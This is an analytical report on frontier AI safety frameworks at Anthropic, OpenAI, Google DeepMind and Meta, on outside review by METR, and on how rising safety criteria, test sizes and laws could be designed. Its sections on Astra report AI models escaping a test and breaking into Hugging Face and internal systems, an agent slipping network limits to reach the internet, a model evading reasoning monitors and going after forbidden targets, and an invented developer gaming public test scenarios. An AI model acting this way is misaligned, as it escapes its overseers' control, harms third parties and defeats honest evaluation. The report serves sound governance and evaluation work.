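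Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3.0 among nine complaints about Anthropic in October. Calvin also objected that the company had created a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He pointed to costly decisions that favored safety, such as delaying the Mythos model and filtering biological content very strictly. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but outsiders can't use them to predict when it will do so again.

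### Outside reviews by METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has been reviewing Anthropic's assessments since before version 3.0. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

The first trial was in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from the company's own models as practice for possible future obligations. METR (2025) published a review alongside it. In version 3.0, Anthropic made outside review compulsory only if a model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Its models did not meet these conditions in February 2026, so it presented the reviews it was running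 as pilots.

The pilots soon revealed problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report that deals with automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests.

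In March, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed the February version and the March revision of an assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In both cases METR expected Anthropic to update the public report, so review could at least get the company to correct its arguments.

In the October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

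If models are safe mainly because of what they cannot do, each improvement in their abilities weakens the case that they are safe, even if the safeguards stay the same. The old policy tried to deal with this by requiring stronger safeguards as abilities grew.

METR's team saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its Risk Report, and these made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after getting Anthropic's comments.

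Anthropic has since given METR much more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that, from 15 October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

METR had also spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing employees about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.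 Anthropic made its own declaration in the securities filing five days later.

If METR is right about July, Anthropic took about four months to declare the threshold, even though doing so placed fairly light demands on the company under its policy. Some of that delay may be due to real uncertainty, since the evidence could be read in several ways. The delay also suggests that outside reviewers can be more willing than the company to say that a model may have crossed a line, though it is hard to be sure from one case.

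Readers cannot easily check METR's judgement, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the same information might have shown whether METR or Anthropic had judged the threshold correctly. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR.

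## The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

When Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had a written rule to halt development of a sufficiently dangerous model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI suspected that one of its models, Astra, had become that dangerous.

### From risk scores to two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It scored each model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

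The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, a High model removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out. A Critical one can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

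OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, when it had previously ruled out any above medium risk. This makes the change sound bigger than it was, because the old limit applied to a model's risk score after safeguards were in place. OpenAI had come to regard that score as flawed, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in a test but comply when a user disguises it. The new version therefore calls for separate evidence that each safeguard works.

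*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the new structure more sensible but objects that the framework doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient.

| Change in April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|
| The Critical cyber threshold refers to many well-protected systems instead of all software | Tighter |
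| A High cyber model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Tighter |
| Critical self-improvement requires a superhuman AI researcher or progress five times as fast for months, where a model that could do AI research by itself used to be enough | Looser |
| OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, and lists nuclear and radiological risks only for further research | Looser |
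| Outsiders check evaluations only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Looser |
| OpenAI may reduce safeguards if a rival has weaker ones | Looser |
| Separate evidence for each safeguard replaces the score with safeguards | Mostly clearer |

### Persuasion and the clause on rivals

In the 2023 version, a model was rated critical for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on its rules for users and monitoring for misuse.

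*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critique, argues in response that society could not cope with persuasion at the critical level, and that a company should track risks long before they become problems. But a safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion is hard to test before release and much vaguer than the risk of a weapons attack. That is a good reason not to let a release depend on a precise persuasion score, but a weaker reason to stop testing, since a company whose releases depend on three other risks will probably put less work into this one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in part when it published a separate framework to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, which covers harmful manipulation.

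The clause on rivals applies if another developer produces a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

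Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises were fixed.

The third condition answers part of this objection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could go down to 5. If the rival has the same clause, it cannot use OpenAI's cut as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI is still the more careful of the two, so the companies don't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But one careless company could still lead OpenAI to halve its safeguards, because the clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum. Japan's Top Runner programme instead bases the standard for everyone on the best product.

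The first condition is also easier to meet than it looks. Once a dangerous model is available, every other company can argue that its own model adds little to the risk, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether that is true of its model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still defends the clause, partly because the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Karnofsky made a similar argument for Anthropic's version 3.0. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

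### Astra and the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI models that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the main model involved was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and later resumed each one after securing it.

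On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI stopped all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had isolated its research environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring, and wanted an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

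OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure only for monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If monitored activity made up half of a company's computing, monitoring would raise the total by about 10%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that OpenAI did not intend to pass the cost directly to customers.

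OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after a short delay. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, and OpenAI released it two days later. The formal declaration halted nothing, because OpenAI had already judged the safeguards sufficient. However, OpenAI had acted on its suspicion three weeks earlier, when it could easily have justified waiting for more evidence.

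It was slower to revise its rules. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in September 2026 it was still judging Astra by the 2025 definitions. The earlier change to the cyber threshold may have mattered, since no test could have shown that Astra could break into all software.

OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but came mostly from its own tests. In one test modelled on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The new monitoring relies partly on that reasoning, so Astra's good results are harder to interpret than they would be if it were as easy to monitor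 as Sol.

### The September pause and safety cases

On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed two things: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low.)

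The first assumption was wrong and the second was right. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's written rule was stricter than what it could do in practice. A month before, it had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

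OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the 2025 framework, most safeguards depended on evidence that a model was dangerous. A safety case requires the developer to show that continuing is safe, so ambiguous test results count against going ahead. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it did not think it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

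OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages in a model's life: research, internal use and release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 gives the details:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
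| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers | The same training, filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This system would have prevented much of the delay in September if staff had given the order promptly.

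The reviews also cover internal use, which the old rules about release largely missed. A model used by staff can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages, so a review at release would come too late for some risks. But OpenAI still makes the decisions itself. The 2025 framework lets its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group, although the company's board can reverse the decision. After the July breach, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigations of it.

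### Whether the threshold or the incidents did more

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports OpenAI's position that the August measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach. The order of events and the scope of each measure help to distinguish the effect of the breach from that of growing capabilities, but only roughly.

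| Measure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, July | The breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Mainly the breach |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | Both |
| Strictest security for all work on Astra | The threshold |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
| Monitoring training and tests with tools for models at Sol's level or above | The breach |
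| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | The September incident |

In its September account, OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the breach and was needed to secure the training infrastructure, while in its August account it gives both reasons. The Critical threshold cannot explain the wider monitoring, which covers models like Sol that OpenAI had rated only High.

The incidents therefore seem to have caused more of the tightening, and the written policy had not provided for them. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to verify the information and review its safeguards if it found they weren't working, but not to pause. OpenAI had also expected the greatest danger during development to come from models above the Critical threshold, but the model that broke into another company in July was below it, since Astra was the first model declared Critical.

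The threshold still gave OpenAI a reason to restrict Astra before Astra had harmed anyone, which the incidents could not do. IIHS can wait for crash data because each crash does limited harm, but a company cannot safely wait for a catastrophic cyberattack before deciding where to set a threshold. The new rule on unresolved alerts complements the capability threshold by adding a trigger based on a model's behavior.

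Other companies may respond differently to OpenAI's incidents than to their own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic had also found that its models broke into real systems during tests.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* shows that the company has revised its framework three times since May 2024. The framework's main capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. By version 2.0, in February 2025, these levels covered misuse and models that deceive their developers, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

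| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation | Tighter |
| 3.0 | Redefines critical levels to focus on the most serious threats | Clearer, perhaps looser |
| 3.0 | Requires an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable | Clearer |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones | Tighter |
| 3.1 | Raises one of its security standards | Tighter |
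| 3.1 | Merges the risks from misalignment and automated AI research, and adds a governance section | Mostly clearer |

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). This weakens the argument that nobody can usefully test for this risk before release, but it doesn't show that the tests are accurate enough to base a release decision on.

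The redefined critical levels are harder to judge. Google DeepMind (2025) said it redefined them to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. If fewer models meet the narrower definitions, the change loosens the framework. The lower levels in version 3.1 may make up for this, because models would reach them earlier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement but finds the governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement.

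Meta had no framework at the end of 2024, so publishing one in February 2025 was a tightening. The framework called for Meta to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold, and to withhold a model at its high threshold until safeguards had reduced the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share, though the details differ. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that these details matter a great deal, because a company can satisfy a commitment to halt development by halting some work for a few weeks.

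OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the five conditions a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet these conditions. OpenAI also modelled its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards on Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had hoped that competitors would copy its good practices, but companies can also copy each other's reasons for leaving a risk out.

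## Designing rising safety criteria for frontier AI models

A company that writes its own safety framework can tighten or loosen it at will. An outside rater of AI models could learn from crash tests and energy labels, but frontier AI differs from cars and refrigerators in ways that affect almost every choice in designing the criteria.

Models change within months, so a rating that lasts six years would soon describe a product nobody uses. Testers have to measure the harm a model could help cause and how well its safeguards prevent that harm, and a developer may prefer a low score on potential harm. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so any one of them can shift an average or a market share. IIHS can buy a car and crash it, but testers can't evaluate an unreleased model until its developer gives them access.

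### What to tighten

When the EU tightened its car emissions limits but kept a weak test, carmakers had more to gain from gaming the test. A rater with a limited budget should therefore usually improve the test before tightening the threshold. For AI, that means using new scenarios in every round, because models quickly saturate fixed sets of prompts. It also means requiring a minimum result for each type of situation, as Euro NCAP does for each stage, so that a good average can't hide dangerous behavior in one of them.

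Dangerous abilities need different treatment, because safety criteria should not reward a model for being bad at biology. Tightening here means requiring stronger safeguards at a lower level of ability, or on weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of ability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

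Testers also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, or they may mistake a refusal for an inability. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the part reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code must, with some exceptions, give independent evaluators free access to the released model's least safeguarded version.

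### What the threshold follows

A rater can work out a threshold from the amount of harm it is willing to accept. Suppose that AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a year in which they could exceed their authority, and that one unauthorised action in 1,000 causes a serious incident. If the rater accepts at most ten serious incidents a year, the highest acceptable failure rate is

10 / (100,000,000 × 0.001) = 0.01%

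If use grows tenfold, the limit falls to 0.001%, whether or not developers have become better at safety. Developers therefore cannot loosen the threshold by holding back safety improvements. But the inputs used to set it are partly guesses, and testers would need an enormous number of runs to verify such low rates.

If the threshold is based on the best model, at least one developer can already meet it. Japan sets its Top Runner targets this way, and does so fairly quickly. With so few frontier developers, though, the leader would largely set its own next target and might hold back, as television makers apparently did. Using the second-best model, as AILuminate does among small open models, weakens the incentive to hold back. The safest model may also be safe only because it can do less than its rivals.

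A market-share trigger, like Energy Star's, tightens an award's criteria when so many products qualify that the award no longer distinguishes between them. With four equally large developers, however, the share jumps from 25% to 50% when a second one qualifies. The trigger also doesn't determine how much to tighten the criteria, and it may never be reached, so the rater still needs fixed steps and a date for reviewing the threshold.

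Minimum safety criteria should be set according to risk, because a dangerous model is no more acceptable when every rival is equally dangerous. An award for exceeding the minimum is meant to help buyers choose, so it seems reasonable to tighten its criteria once a set share of the market meets them.

### Who decides, and how much notice to give

Companies know their models best but have an interest in easy criteria. Governments have more legitimacy but can move slowly, as they did with the EU's energy labels. The EU also wrote the details of its tyre label into legislation and then could not update them without a new law. It would be sensible for legislators to set the minimum criteria and the procedure for raising them, and for an independent technical body to design the tests.

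A regulator's formal authority is not enough if companies define the terms of safety evaluation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still largely decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare companies, but it would not prevent a company from making poor choices.

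*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of only checking those a company selects. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, would be able to revoke accreditation.

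AI developers can change their products much faster than carmakers, so they need less notice of new criteria than Euro NCAP gives. Six months' notice of the thresholds and the general types of test would probably be enough for most changes. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years covers several generations of models, so emergency updates might be needed more often than they expect.

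### What to hide, and when ratings expire

Developers should know what a test measures, how the rater grades it and what result they need, but not the specific scenarios. IIHS found weak protection on the passenger side of cars by running a crash test that carmakers had not expected. An AI developer can prepare for a known test much more cheaply than a carmaker can.

Scenarios are hard to keep secret, however, when the model runs on its developer's computers. The Code forbids signatories from training on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission. A rater can't easily check whether they comply, so it should use most scenarios only once or twice. If it publishes them afterwards, outsiders can judge whether the test was fair.

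A Euro NCAP star rating lasts six years or more, but an AI rating needs to expire much sooner. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that each finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A rating could therefore expire after six months or when the developer makes a significant change, whichever comes first. Signatories of the Code already have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

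### How to treat bad news, and how to prevent later loosening

If a developer loses its rating for reporting a failure, it has a reason not to look for failures. Williams and Freund describe a similar incentive under Anthropic's old policy, which made it burdensome to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A rater could instead suspend the rating until the developer fixes the problem and passes a retest, and impose a longer ban if the developer hid a failure.

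Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This rightly protects reporting, but the developer must still address the danger. Reporting deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

Some loosening is reasonable. IIHS, for example, dropped its roof test when it was saturated and federal law already required strong roofs. But a developer should not be able to loosen a criterion just before it becomes expensive to meet. The rater could require several months' notice, keep the old criterion in force during that time, and have an independent reviewer assess the reasons for the change.

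Developers also have less reason to abandon criteria that aren't too burdensome to meet. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises of this kind, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

### How many test runs a threshold needs

Even an agent with no failures in a test may fail sometimes in use. Suppose it fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

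(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound rises to about 4.75/n if testers see one failure and about 6.3/n if they see two.

| Upper bound the rater requires | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Runs needed with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

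One failure in 300 runs therefore raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and one failure in 3,000 runs raises it from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Halving the threshold doubles the number of runs needed, and the 0.01% limit in the earlier example would take 30,000 runs without a failure.

Requiring zero failures can also reject good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, would have at least one failure in 300 runs about 26% of the time. If the rater uses 475 runs and allows one failure, the same agent passes 92% of the time, while an agent with a true failure rate of 1% still has only about a 5% chance of passing.

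The rater must fix the number of runs in advance. If it plans 300 runs and adds 175 if it sees a single failure, the chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes rises from about 5% to 7.5%. Repeated attempts have a larger effect. If a developer submits ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure. A rater should therefore limit retests or publish every attempt.

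The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Running 25 scenarios 12 times each produces 300 runs, but these may provide little more information than running each scenario once. If an agent always fails in one situation out of every 100, there is a 78% chance that none of the 25 scenarios contains such a situation, and repeating them won't expose the failure. More runs also can't correct for a model that recognises the test and behaves better during it.

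A single success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but three hundred failed attempts show only that it rarely succeeds under the conditions tested, and a more skilful user might get further.

### An award followed through two cycles

A rater could give an award to AI agents that avoid unauthorised actions, such as deleting someone else's files. Every January and July, the rater would give each agent a public test, with scenarios anyone can download, and a held-out test, with new scenarios of the same general kinds. Only the held-out test would count. An agent would pass if the 95% upper bound on its rate of unauthorised actions was no higher than the limit.

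The law requires the floor, while the award and its higher tier are voluntary. All ratings expire after six months. If agents with either award carry out at least half of all agent tasks, the limits for both halve in the next round. The table gives the limits and the number of failures each allows in the held-out test.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in each test | 600 | 1,200 |
| Floor | 5% (20 failures) | 5% (47 failures) |
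| Award | 2% (6 failures) | 1% (6 failures) |
| Higher tier | 1% (1 failure) | 0.5% (1 failure) |

Four invented developers take part. The numbers under each test are failures.

| Developer | January: public | January: held-out | January: result | July: public | July: held-out | July: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 1 | Higher tier | 2 | 3 | Award |
| Birch | 5 | 6 | Award | 4 | 5 | Award |
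| Cedar | 14 | 15 | Floor only | 1 | 29 | Floor only |
| Elm | 28 | 30 | Below the floor | 38 | 40 | Floor only |

In January Ash has 35% of the market and Birch 30%. Together they pass the 50% trigger, so the rater announces stricter limits for July. Elm has to take its agent off the market until it meets the floor.

By July, Birch has cut its failure rate in the held-out test from 1% to 0.4% and keeps its award under the stricter limit. Ash has changed little and falls to the lower award. Without the expiry rule, it could still advertise the higher award it won in January, although Birch has nearly caught up. Elm's failure rate has fallen from 5% to 3.3%, so it can sell its agent again.

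Cedar has trained its agent on the public scenarios. Its failure rate on them has dropped from 2.3% to 0.1%, but its failure rate on the held-out test has barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.4%. If the public test had counted, Cedar would have won the higher tier and beaten Ash. The other developers don't show a wide gap between the two tests, so Cedar's gap probably isn't due to the held-out scenarios becoming harder.

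Chance still affects the results. If Birch's true failure rate in January was 1%, it would have had about a 40% chance of losing the award on a second set of 600 runs. The rater should therefore publish the number of failures along with the award.

Ash could have avoided reaching the trigger in January only by winning neither award, which would have helped its rivals. Colluding with Birch would be more attractive, and would be easier to arrange in a field of four than among all the world's carmakers. This risk is another reason to review the limits on a fixed date.

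While Elm was off the market, Ash and Birch's combined share rose to 77%, so the limits halve again the next January, and each test grows to 2,400 runs. Three more halvings would bring each test to 19,200 runs. Well before then, the rater should switch to harder scenarios, keeping some of the old ones for comparison.

### Laws that could supply a floor

Four sets of rules require or encourage large developers to have a safety framework, though two do not apply yet. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's SB 53 closely. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first of the three state laws to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

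| Rules | What a company must do when it changes its framework | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Record how and why it changed the framework, and give the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of confirming it | Enforcement powers under the AI Act since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Since January 2026 |
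| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in California | From January 2027, but framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

None of these rules forbids a company from weakening its framework. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and must not make misleading statements about its compliance. It can't quietly ignore a promise, but it can rewrite the promise and explain why. The 30-day period also seems to allow a change to take effect before the public hears of it.

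The bill amending New York's law (New York State Senate, 2026) provides for fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company violates its own framework. The bill also lets a state office adopt further disclosure rules. Illinois has the same maximum fines, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. These fines are small for the largest developers, though a public finding that a company broke its own rules could hurt it more.

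The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check companies against their own standards. If a company loosens its framework, the next auditor will check the company against the looser version. New York passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after negotiations in which industry had a strong influence.

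The Code comes closest to a minimum standard that rises over time. Signatories must keep their framework at least "state-of-the-art", so their obligations should grow as good practice improves. They must assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. They may continue to develop or sell a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped from its own policy. But companies still write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

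A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of its compliance framework. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a compliance framework separate from their main safety framework, and OpenAI describes its compliance document as meeting "baseline legal requirements". The legal rules on changing a framework may therefore not cover the more ambitious promises.

Federal law could strengthen or remove the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override them for three years. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, instead proposes that the federal government require every published framework to meet minimum standards, so that developers could no longer comply just by publishing one.

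AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write a failure rate of 1% into a statute. Legislators could still regulate the procedure for changing safety commitments, for example by requiring companies to publish any weaker commitment 90 days before it takes effect.

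### Proposals for certification

Some proposals rely on incentives. In 2025 the nonprofit Fathom backed California's SB 813, which would have set up voluntary panels to certify AI models and applications. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill did not fully advance, and that Fathom planned a new version that would change the legal protection companies get for taking part.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate the depth of an audit rather than the safety of a model. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception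 by the company. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 to promote such audits, according to Fortune (2026).

They suggest that governments make audits worth having by requiring them when buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and by deciding which AI risks insurers may exclude.

Other proposals would make tests compulsory. Anthropic's June 2026 plan, as Quartz (2026) reported, would require large developers to publish summaries of their test results and have at least one independent evaluator review them. It would also let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have US agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, much as they do for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

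OpenAI wants developers to agree on successive limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before they exceed each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the exact limit or how a developer would pass the check.

One objection is that certification could entrench large firms. If it cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 1% for one earning $500 million. The three state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's plan also exempts smaller companies. This reduces the burden on smaller companies, but one of them might still build a dangerous model. It would be better to base the floor on a model's abilities and subsidise tests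 for companies that can't afford them.

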